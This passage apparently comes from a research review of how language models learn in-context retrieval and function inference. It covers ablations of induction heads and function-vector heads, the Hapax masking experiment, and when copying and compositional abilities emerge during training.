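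Another experiment left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier, such as animals that had followed fruits. For the letter tasks, it blocked attention only to labels, line breaks and colons. In Llama, blocking this attention pattern in the top 1 percent of heads reduced performance about as much as disabling those heads. In InternLM, it usually reduced performance more. This is good evidence that the heads contribute through induction-like attention.

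Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, found even larger effects in Llama-3.1-8B on versions of the same tasks. Disabling three or more of the model's 1,024 heads lowered its accuracy at labelling patterned letter strings by about 75 percentage points. However, disabling three heads made it better at labelling strings without a pattern, so part of the change was a shift towards one answer. The researchers also zeroed the heads' attention instead of using averages, and the model began to produce broken output as they disabled more heads. Llama-2-13B behaved similarly, while Qwen2.5-7B degraded more smoothly. The drop in accuracy therefore can't be attributed to a loss of in-context learning alone.

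Removing only a few heads can also understate the importance of induction. When Wang disabled the five highest-scoring induction heads in several models, the benefit from copying fell by 3.6 to 63.7 percent, depending on the model. If copying can persist after such an ablation, few-shot accuracy that also persists would be weak evidence about whether function inference uses induction.

### Heads that score highly on both measures

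Yin and Steinhardt addressed two problems with the few-shot experiments. The answer was always one of the labels in the prompt, and a head with a high induction score might also do something else. They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

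The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function vector (FV) score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15 percent in the other five. FV heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly highly on FV score. Disabling many heads in order of their induction score therefore also disables some that carry function vectors.

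Yin and Steinhardt first ran the ablation without correcting for this, removing between 1 and 20 percent of heads. As in earlier work, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but removing FV heads reduced it further. The effects of removing induction heads and FV heads converged as the share removed grew, possibly because the two sets had more heads in common.

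They then repeated the experiment with what they call *exclusion*, leaving the top 2 percent of FV heads intact when removing induction heads, and vice versa. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, for example, so removing the 10 percent with the highest induction scores means removing about 102 heads while skipping any of the 20 strongest FV heads.

To avoid testing the heads on the tasks used to find them, they calculated FV scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads with low FV scores reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads with low induction scores reduced it substantially. The difference between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the effects were similar, so results from tiny models may not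 apply to larger ones.

The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads, although this gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads. The token-loss difference, which Olsson and colleagues used as their measure, and few-shot accuracy therefore depend mostly on different heads.

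This is the best evidence that trained models don't need specialized induction heads for most function inference, but it has weaknesses. FV heads are selected for their effect on few-shot answers, albeit on other tasks, while induction heads are selected only for where they attend on random tokens. A fairer comparison would also select induction heads by how much they contribute to copying. The exclusion also leaves in place heads that score highly on both measures, and these might help with few-shot tasks partly by doing induction. The experiment shows that heads with *only* the induction property matter little, but induction could still play a part.

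FV heads may not be a single kind of head either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tests candidate FV heads on two families of rules in three Pythia models and divides the heads into "writers" and "cancellers". If these have opposing effects, as the names suggest, disabling both shows only their net effect. The method may also work better in some models than others. In most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested, adding a function vector to a prompt with shuffled labels restored most of the lost accuracy, but in Pythia-2.8B it did not.

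### Induction heads that become function vector heads

Even if a trained model barely uses its induction heads for function inference, it might have needed them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt traced heads through the training of the Pythia models and found that many of the final FV heads had once had induction scores comparable to those of specialized induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, well before FV scores rose.

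They offer two conjectures to explain this:

- **Induction heads are an early version of FV heads.** A model first learns induction because it is simpler. Some of those heads then develop into FV heads, which are better at few-shot tasks, and gradually stop doing induction.
- **FV heads combine induction with another mechanism.** These heads never stop doing induction. Their induction scores fall only because their attention also has to support other functions.

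The conjecture that induction is a stepping stone fits the one-way change, the later appearance of FV heads, and the small effect of removing pure induction heads from finished models. It doesn't explain why some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training. The conjecture that FV heads combine two mechanisms would explain why the scores are correlated. But it implies that FV heads with low induction scores should be less important, and removing them still does a lot of damage. Yin and Steinhardt consider this a significant problem for the second conjecture and lean towards the first.

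Neither conjecture establishes that induction is necessary for function inference. A head that starts with high induction scores may have needed to learn induction first, or it may have been suited to learning both induction and function inference. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to find out.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran a closely related experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method, Hapax, changes what the model learns from instead of intervening on the heads. It is named after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

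Normally, every token in a training text contributes to the loss. Hapax leaves out any token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning one that completes a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same context. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the set of masked positions is

$$\mathcal M = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \ \text{for some}\ i < j \,\},$$

and the training loss is the average of $-\log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$ over all other positions. The model still reads the masked tokens, but it gets no credit for predicting them.

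Take this sentence, treating each word as a token:

> my aunt fed the parrot while my aunt sang

The second "my" and the last word, "sang", count towards the loss because "while my" and "aunt sang" are new pairs. The second "aunt" doesn't count, because "my aunt" has already appeared. When predicting the last word, an induction head would look back to the first "aunt" and wrongly raise the probability of "fed".

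The same is true at every position that counts towards the loss. If the current token has appeared before, it was never followed by the correct next token, since otherwise the rule would have masked that position. So Hapax penalizes copying the token after an earlier match, rather than only removing the reward for it.

The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which masked 31.7 percent of the tokens. By the end of training, the Hapax model was 66 percent less accurate, in relative terms, than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random tokens. In the February 2026 version of the experiment, it correctly picked the first of five words in a list 17.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for the ordinary model.

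A third model was trained with as many masked positions as the Hapax model, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated tokens with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the Hapax model. Having fewer tokens to learn from therefore can't explain the Hapax model's low accuracy.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Although the tasks don't require copying, some have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the examples by chance. They therefore also ran a version in which no example had the same answer as the query. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

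| Type of task | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary, answer kept out of examples | Hapax, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

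With the usual prompts, the Hapax model was ahead on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. With the answer kept out of the examples, it was ahead on 26 of 28. The February 2026 version used 26 tasks and gave similar results. The Hapax model led on 13 of the 21 tasks with significant differences, and on 24 of 25 with the answer kept out.

These counts overstate the Hapax model's advantage. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews and the query is favourable. If the answer can't appear in the examples, all five must be labelled "negative", so the prompt no longer shows the distinction between the two labels. In the February version, the ordinary model got 2.8 percent of these right and the Hapax model 35.4 percent, mainly because the Hapax model is less likely to repeat a label that has just appeared.

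With the usual prompts, the Hapax model did far worse on the sentence-level tasks, which include classifying sentiment and news topics. This fits the view that models classify text partly by retrieving labels from similar examples. If so, a model that can't copy well would have trouble producing a label, even if it encoded the sentence's meaning.

The linguistic tasks, such as forming plurals and past tenses, are a cleaner comparison because their answers are almost never in the examples, so keeping them out changes nothing. The Hapax model did significantly better than the ordinary model on all four, despite receiving a training signal from almost a third fewer tokens. With the answer kept out of the examples, its average accuracy on the abstractive tasks also began to rise at about the same point in training as the ordinary model's. If strong copying were a prerequisite for this kind of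 function inference, the Hapax model should have learned it later or not at all.

### What the Hapax result leaves open

The Hapax model still had some induction heads. In the February version, the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores averaged 40 percent, compared with 61 percent in the ordinary model, and one head scored nearly 100 percent. But six of the ten attended to the right place without copying the token there, and they made the correct token less likely when the model had to continue a repeated sequence.

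The researchers suggest that this attention pattern arises easily once a model has previous-token heads, which it needs for other purposes. To test this, they took the output of a layer containing such heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and patched it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the model's heads rose only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.122, but those heads had not been trained at all.

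FV heads still formed in the Hapax model and still mattered for abstractive tasks. Hapax doesn't completely rule out the stepping-stone conjecture, because some of these heads could have developed from heads that attended like induction heads but didn't copy. The result is much stronger evidence against the idea that a model must become good at copying, or go through an abrupt change when induction heads form, before it can infer functions.

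The researchers also tried a stricter mask, because a model could still benefit from copying after an approximate match between nearly interchangeable tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This mask also covered pairs of sufficiently similar tokens, which removed 52.5 percent of the training signal. Copying accuracy fell by 89 percent relative to the ordinary model. But with the usual prompts, the stricter model outperformed the ordinary model on only 7 of the 24 abstractive tasks with significant differences, and on 16 of 26 when the answer was kept out of the prompt. In the February version, its accuracy on sentiment was zero.

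This could mean that function inference benefits from approximate copying, or that the model learned less because the rule discarded many tokens that copying could not have predicted. The random-mask control matched the ordinary Hapax mask and ran for only 5,000 steps, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Scale is another limitation. The main comparison used 1-billion-parameter models and one random seed per condition. The study also included runs with other seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters, and the larger models showed similar trends. Average accuracy was only around 20 percent. Most of the tasks, such as naming capitals or forming plurals, test task recognition, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that copies poorly could learn an entirely new function from its prompt.

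### What the jump in the loss measures

The same models provide a direct test of the premise about timing. Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference jumps when induction heads form. The ordinary model in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* shows this jump, but the Hapax model's token-loss difference gets worse over training, even as the model learns the abstractive tasks.

As a text gets longer, more of its token pairs repeat earlier ones, so a model that can't copy is at a greater disadvantage at the 500th token than at the 50th. A falling score can therefore reflect poor copying, even if the model is learning to use its context in other ways.

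The researchers recalculated the difference using only texts in which copying could not correctly predict either the 50th or the 500th token. The sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. Both still benefited from a longer context, but the improvement was gradual.

The jump thus mostly shows that the model has learned to copy. It coincides with induction heads because both reflect the same ability, so there is little reason to treat it as the start of function inference. Excluding copyable tokens makes the token-loss difference a better measure of other uses of context, but it still doesn't isolate function inference, because topic and style also contribute to it.

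### Giving a model extra practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did almost the reverse of the Hapax experiment. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and added short copying exercises to their training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. Other models got exercises with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. The exercises were frequent at first and became rarer until they stopped. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some ordinary text.

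At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers but didn't improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the models with and without exercises scored about the same. On 19 tasks of the kind used to study function vectors, they were also comparable at the smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on ordinary text was clearly the best. The exercises also made every model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps because they replaced some of it in training.

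More induction activity is therefore not enough to improve function inference. However, Sabry and Belz also disabled the strongest induction heads in each trained model, and here the results favour a role for induction. The table shows the relative change in performance on the 19 tasks:

| Model | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | With copying exercises, induction heads removed | With copying exercises, random heads removed |
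|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones in every model, and the most damage in models trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created several heads that could replace one another, so no single group was essential. A head can have a high induction score without the model relying on it much.

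These results contradict Yin and Steinhardt less directly than they might seem to. Sabry and Belz didn't exclude FV heads from the ablation, so some of the damage may come from heads that are both induction heads and FV heads. Their 19 tasks also included picking a word from a list, which requires copying. The models were small, and removing random heads improved the smallest one by 17 percent, so these measurements are very noisy.

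### Induction heads that use more context

The premise about abstraction has the strongest evidence behind it. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested sequences that a simple induction head can't predict. Suppose a prompt consists of these three chunks, repeated in random order:

> a b c, b c a, c b a

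The token "c" is followed by "a" in the second chunk and by "b" in the third. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" can't determine which token comes next, so it also has to use the tokens before "c". The researchers made the task harder still by combining chunks into larger repeating units, so that the next chunk depends on the larger unit it belongs to.

All three Qwen2.5 models tested, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Some induction heads, mostly in later layers, gradually learned to attend to the token that had followed in the right kind of chunk. Induction heads in earlier layers did not adapt. Disabling all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest perform much worse, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

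The adaptive heads rely on what the researchers call *context-matching heads*, which attend to one or more preceding tokens and pass information about them forward. A simple classifier could predict from their outputs whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one, with over 90 percent accuracy for some heads. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, disabling one of these heads almost completely removed the preference of an induction head in the next layer for tokens from the right chunk, although the induction head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

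Similar heads work on ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then says that the writer, after seeing the Alamo, realized how much they liked "San". An adaptive induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early induction head attended to both about equally. The adaptive heads also attended more to the correct word across 32 such prompts.

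So induction heads can do considerably more than match the current token. But in all of these tasks, the answer is somewhere in the prompt, so the heads are still doing in-context retrieval, only with a better similarity measure. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their circuit could infer abstract relationships from a few examples.

### Models that rely on induction heads more

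How much a model uses induction heads also depends on its architecture and training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters with two alternatives, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A *grown* model starts with a few layers and periodically duplicates some of them, and the copies then train separately. A *looped* model passes its activations through the same block of layers more than once, so it needs fewer parameters for the same depth.

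Duplicating layers duplicates their heads. In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training all descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of them came from two heads that did induction before the first duplication.

Kapl and colleagues then ran ablations with exclusion on 19 few-shot tasks. In all three models, removing FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. This replicates Yin and Steinhardt's main result in new models, including two with quite different designs.

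But when they removed a larger share of the heads, removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Since the ablation spared the strongest FV heads, overlap with those heads can't explain the difference. The near-random effect that Yin and Steinhardt found is therefore not a fixed property of large transformers.

The effect of removing heads also depends on the position of the predicted token. With 9 percent of heads removed, the damage from losing FV heads levelled off after the early part of a text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing over the 4,096-token context. In the grown and looped models, induction heads became more important than FV heads for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary model, FV heads remained more important throughout.

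## When each ability appears during training

The Hapax experiment suggests that a model can learn to infer functions without becoming good at copying, but models may still normally learn to copy first. Induction heads form after only a few billion tokens of training, and many heads that later carry function vectors start out as induction heads, which suggests that retrieval comes before function inference. Other experiments have found a different order, or an ability that appears and then fades, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

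### Training data that makes a model use its context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why transformers learn to use examples in a prompt when nobody trains them to do so. They trained small transformers on images and labels instead of text. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A sequence had eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict.

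Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could get the answer in two ways. It could memorize every character's label in its weights (*in-weights learning*), or, if the final character had appeared earlier in the sequence, it could copy the label from there. In "bursty" sequences, the final character appeared three times among the first eight images. Another character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't simply repeat the most common label. The remaining sequences used images drawn at random.

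Two tests then showed which method a model had learned. One used four drawings each of two characters the model had never seen, with one character randomly labeled 0 and the other 1. Memorized labels could not help, and guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. The other test used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the final character appeared nowhere else in the sequence, so the model had to rely on memory. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

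Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the first test and worse on the second. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did adding rotated and mirrored versions to reach 12,800. With more characters, each one appears less often in training, which makes memorizing harder. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, stayed at chance on the first test.

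Most models learned either to memorize characters or to use the context, at the expense of the other method. Models could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar pattern. These models memorized the most common characters and used the context for new ones.

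The prompt in the test of context use always contains the correct label, so a model can pass by finding another drawing of the same character and copying the label after it. This is in-context retrieval with a similarity measure that ignores differences in handwriting. The results are therefore good evidence about when transformers learn to retrieve, but weak evidence about when they learn to infer functions.

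### An ability that appears and then fades

Chan and colleagues trained their models for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. These models learned to label new characters from the context, then gradually lost the ability while their training loss kept falling.

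The ability faded more slowly in wider models and with more characters, but not consistently in deeper models. A moderately skewed distribution of characters delayed the whole process. Penalizing large weights seemed to stop the fading for as long as the researchers trained, but those models learned little or nothing in their weights. Singh and colleagues suggest that some attention always goes to positions that don't match, so copying never gives as confident a prediction as a memorized label. Further training would then keep favouring memory even after both methods give the right answer.

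Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, that memory doesn't completely replace the use of context. They trained a two-layer model on sequences with two labelled images of characters before the final one. At the end of training, the model was barely better than chance if the correct label was missing from the context. If the correct label was there but paired with the wrong image, the model chose it over the other label 98.7 percent of the time. The model had memorized which label belonged to each character, but it could only produce that label by finding it in the context and copying it.

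The researchers also swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the model mostly followed the swapped labels, but by the end it always gave the labels it had learned in training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

The second-layer heads copied labels under both strategies. Early in training, the first-layer heads attended to the previous token, which let the second-layer heads work as induction heads and match the final image to an earlier one. The first-layer heads later switched to attending to their own position, while the second layer hardly changed. The model kept copying labels but relied less and less on the pairings in the context to choose them. The early strategy persisted when the matching image in the context was the same drawing as the final one.

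These findings don't show that language models lose function inference, or even retrieval, if they train for too long. The 2023 study found the same fading when word vectors from LLaMA models replaced the images, but its models didn't train on ordinary text. Text has a huge vocabulary with skewed word frequencies, and both properties delayed the fading.

### Copying that improves after the loss has settled

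*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measured retrieval in a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens of text. Each test prompt contained 50 strings of random tokens, averaging 18 tokens each, and then repeated the first 12 tokens of one string. The model had to supply the next six tokens of that string.

The training loss levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. The researchers compare this to *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after fitting its training data. The comparison is loose, because the loss here measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, where long random strings rarely repeat. A model can get much better at copying such strings while its loss barely changes.

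The token-loss difference in the same kind of model had stopped growing after about 1.85 billion tokens. By that measure, in-context learning had finished developing long before the surge in copying, even though the token-loss difference also largely reflects copying. The copying test is much harder. A model may need only one good match to complete a name in ordinary text, but in the copying test it has to pick one of 50 strings that nearly fill its context and copy six tokens without a mistake. A model that copies each token correctly 80 percent of the time would get all six right only 26 percent of the time, and one at 95 percent would succeed 74 percent of the time. Part of the surge may therefore be steady improvement that looks abrupt because of the scoring.

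The timing of copying also depended on the number of weight updates rather than the amount of text. When Lv and colleagues halved or doubled the batch size (the amount of text used for each update), the models still learned to copy after around 38,000 updates, though they had been trained on very different numbers of tokens. A higher learning rate made copying appear earlier. The number of training tokens at which an ability appears is therefore hard to compare between models trained with different settings.

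### Resuming an interrupted sequence

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, combined retrieval and function inference in one task. Their sequences consist of vectors with five numbers each, where every vector comes from the previous one by the same rule:

$$x_{i+1} = U x_i.$$

The matrix $U$ is orthogonal, so it changes a vector's direction but not its length. Each sequence has a different $U$, which the model has to infer from the vectors. The researchers cut several sequences into segments, mixed the segments together and labeled each one by its sequence. They reassigned the labels in every training example, so the model could learn what a label stood for only from the context.

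Here is a simpler version with two numbers per vector:

> A: (1, 0), (0, 1); B: (3, 0), (−3, 0); A:

Sequence A rotates by a quarter turn at each step and sequence B by a half turn, so the next vector is (−1, 0). To predict it, the model has to use the label "A" to find where that sequence stopped, then apply a quarter turn. Once (−1, 0) is in the context, the model can predict the following vector without the label. Because (−1, 0) has length 1, it must belong to sequence A, and another quarter turn gives (0, −1). In the full task too, the latest vector normally shows which sequence has resumed.

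The model needs the inferred rule for both predictions, and neither answer is a copy of an earlier vector. Only the first prediction also requires the model to recall a sequence from an arbitrary label alone.

The main model, a transformer with 2.4 million parameters, learned to start afresh on new sequences after about 2 million training examples. Its second and later predictions after a label also began to improve early. The first prediction stayed poor for much longer, although the label and the context together contained the information needed to make it. It improved abruptly after about 15 million examples when the context held one earlier sequence, and after closer to 25 million when it held five.

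To find out what the model relied on, Daniels and colleagues changed the test sequences. When they replaced the final label with that of another sequence in the context, the first prediction went wrong but later ones hardly changed. They also made all the sequences reach the same vector at the point where one resumed, so that this vector could no longer be used to tell which one was continuing. The first prediction was still good, but the second was poor, even though the label gave the model all the information it needed. The model had therefore learned to use the label for its first prediction but not to use it properly for its second.

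The label still somewhat influenced later predictions. Late in training, when a resumed sequence had a label that had not appeared before, the model treated it partly as a new sequence, which also disrupted the second and third predictions.

The researchers then removed as many connections between the model's components as they could while preserving one of the two predictions. The table shows the mean squared error with five sequences in the context:

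| Version of the model | Connections | Error on first prediction | Error on second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Pruned for the first prediction | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Pruned for the second prediction | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two pruned circuits shared no connections, and each was much worse at the other's prediction. This is strong evidence of separate mechanisms in this model, although the pruning used only one arrangement of sequences and a model from an earlier training run.

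A similar gap appeared in OLMo-2-7B, a language model with publicly available checkpoints. Each prompt contained two examples of English text with Spanish translations, labelled "X:" and "Y:", followed by new text to translate. Accuracy on the first token of the answer jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. The gap disappeared when the labels were "English:" and "Spanish:". The model could already translate, so the ability it learned late was task recognition, in this case inferring what the arbitrary labels meant from two examples, rather than retrieval of an answer.

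The first prediction in the vector task requires the model to find the right sequence and apply its rule, so the model could hardly make this prediction correctly before learning to apply rules. These results therefore don't show that retrieval in general develops after function inference.

### Copying the closest example or combining two definitions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a prompt in which copying a similar example and working out the rule give different answers. A prompt of this kind might be:

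> small lom = lom-ka
> big tev = tev-ri
> one dar = dar-su
> many pib = pib-ot
> small one gan = gan-ka-su
> small many hul = hul-ka-ot
> big one ros = ros-ri-su
> big many fip =

The first four lines show that "big" adds "-ri" and "many" adds "-ot", so the correct answer is "fip-ri-ot". The closest example is "big one ros", and copying its endings gives "fip-ri-su". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorized them. The researchers compare the probabilities of these two answers:

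$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}} + p_{\text{correct}}}.$$

If the model gives the copied answer a probability of 0.06 and the correct one 0.02, then $P(\text{copy})$ is 0.75.

Six of the 17 models tested had a $P(\text{copy})$ of at least 0.70, eight were at or below 0.30, and three were in between. The six copying models were five Pythia models and the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Size alone doesn't explain the split, since Pythia-12B scored 0.80 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09. When the models had to rank all four combinations of endings, Pythia-12B put the correct one first on 7 percent of prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 86 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The copying models did worse than that because they consistently preferred a wrong answer.

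This test doesn't completely separate retrieval from function inference. Both endings of the correct answer are in the prompt, and a model could retrieve "-ri" by looking up "big" and "-ot" by looking up "many". The two answers differ only in the last ending, so a model may choose between them by choosing what to look up. To produce the whole word, though, the model must assemble a combination that the prompt never shows.

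### How the balance shifted in OLMo-2-7B

To see which part of the prompt determined the answer, Yang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to selected words when it answered. They measured how this changed the margin between the two answers, $m = \log p_{\text{correct}} - \log p_{\text{copied}}$, and compared two effects:

$$D = |\Delta m_{\text{closest ending}}| - |\Delta m_{\text{requested value}}|.$$

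In the prompt above, the closest ending is "-su" in the "big one" example, and the requested value is "many" in the last line. A positive $D$ means the example has more influence. Blocking the closest ending in Pythia-2.8B moved the margin from −2.1 to +2.6 nats, so the model came to prefer the correct answer. Blocking the requested value in Qwen3-8B moved the margin from +8.9 to −1.5 nats, so the model stopped preferring the correct answer.

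The checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B show when this balance changed:

| Behaviour | Criterion | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starts its answer with the new word | Over 85% of prompts | 11 billion |
| Gives the correct ending for size alone | 70% | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt | 50% | 224 billion |
| Gives the correct ending for the other attribute alone | 70% | 338 billion |
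| Requested value has more influence than closest ending | $D$ turns negative | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first among four | Over 25% | 1.46 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination without choices | 15% | 3.6 trillion |

The model could do each part of the task long before it could combine them, and it began to give more weight to the question while its accuracy was still below chance. On a second set of prompts, its accuracy rose above chance at 1.79 trillion tokens. The last two criteria are low, so the model met them when the ability was beginning to appear but not yet reliable. At the end of its main training run, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model wrote the missing form on only 17 percent of prompts.

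The order varied with the version of the task and the model. In a version with short codes instead of made-up words, OLMo-2-7B wrote missing combinations at 131 billion tokens and ranked them above chance at 143 billion, well before it met the criterion for writing combinations it had been shown. On the made-up words, seven of 17 training runs ended above chance, and OLMo-3-7B and Comma, a model from another group, followed the same order as OLMo-2-7B. In an older OLMo model, $D$ changed sign repeatedly and stayed negative only after accuracy had begun to rise.

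Pythia's training ended at 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2-7B had not yet made the switch after that many tokens, so the Pythia models might have needed more text. But more text isn't always enough, because another OLMo model still tended to copy after 5 trillion tokens.

### Training that leads to the combined answer

If copying prevents a model from combining the definitions, the model should give the correct answer when copying is suppressed. To test this, the researchers continued training SmolLM2-360M with a penalty on how much the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer attended to the closest ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from over 0.3 to under 0.01, but $P(\text{copy})$ was still 0.56 and 0.57 in the two runs, and the model never wrote the missing form.

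Part of the reason is that components other than the ten heads also promoted the copied answer. Making the copied answer less likely also doesn't necessarily make the correct one more likely. In the earlier numerical example, reducing the copied answer's probability from 0.06 to 0.01 would lower $P(\text{copy})$ from 0.75 to 0.33, even if the correct answer's probability stayed at 0.02.

Ablating 16 strong induction heads in Pythia-2.8B had a similar result. When the researchers supplied the correct start of the word, the model's accuracy at choosing the next ending rose from 18 to 49 percent. When the model had to write the whole missing form itself, accuracy rose only from 5 to 11 percent, and accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt fell from 81 to 56 percent.

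Training on definition lookup worked much better. The researchers continued training SmolLM2-1.7B after replacing 3 percent of its text with synthetic documents containing definitions of endings, questions asking for combinations, and the answers. The words and endings differed from those in the test. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, $P(\text{copy})$ had fallen from 0.82 to near zero. After a billion tokens, the model wrote the missing form on 99.4 percent of prompts, compared with 1.3 percent after the same amount of ordinary training. Passages from real documents that defined a term and later used it had no such effect.

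In experiments with SmolLM2-360M, synthetic documents in which every requested combination already appeared on another word worked about as well as documents with missing combinations. Repeated practice at answering a question from temporary definitions seems to be what matters.

The resulting ability was narrow. Similar training brought five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters close to perfect on the made-up words, but it didn't reliably improve their results on other tests of combining rules. In a separate experiment, SmolLM2-1.7B was trained on exercises that defined labels, terms or rules and then asked about them. Its accuracy at classifying questions with made-up labels rose by 17.6 percentage points, but it did no better on the made-up words. Training directly on the word task didn't reproduce the long delay seen in OLMo-2-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, the shift in influence and the rise in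 accuracy both came within about 20 steps.

### Why the order differs between experiments

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, following 91 simple tasks through up to a trillion tokens of training in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying a word did appear first. Changing words to upper or lower case came next, followed by grammatical forms, translation, and many tasks that combine several steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

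This order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, when the researchers dated each ability to the point where a model reached a fixed accuracy. The agreement fell substantially when they used a fraction of each model's best score instead. A model that never exceeds 10 percent accuracy, for example, reaches half its best score at 5 percent. Combined tasks appeared no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of the parts in 19, and before both in three.

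Repeating a single word is far easier than finding one of 50 random strings and completing it exactly, so models could learn to copy early and still show the late surge that Lv and colleagues found. Function inference tasks vary at least as much in difficulty. Changing a word to upper case only requires a model to recognize a familiar task, while the made-up endings require it to combine mappings it has never seen. An easy case of function inference can therefore appear before a hard case of retrieval. Even when one ability appears first, that doesn't show that the other depends on it.

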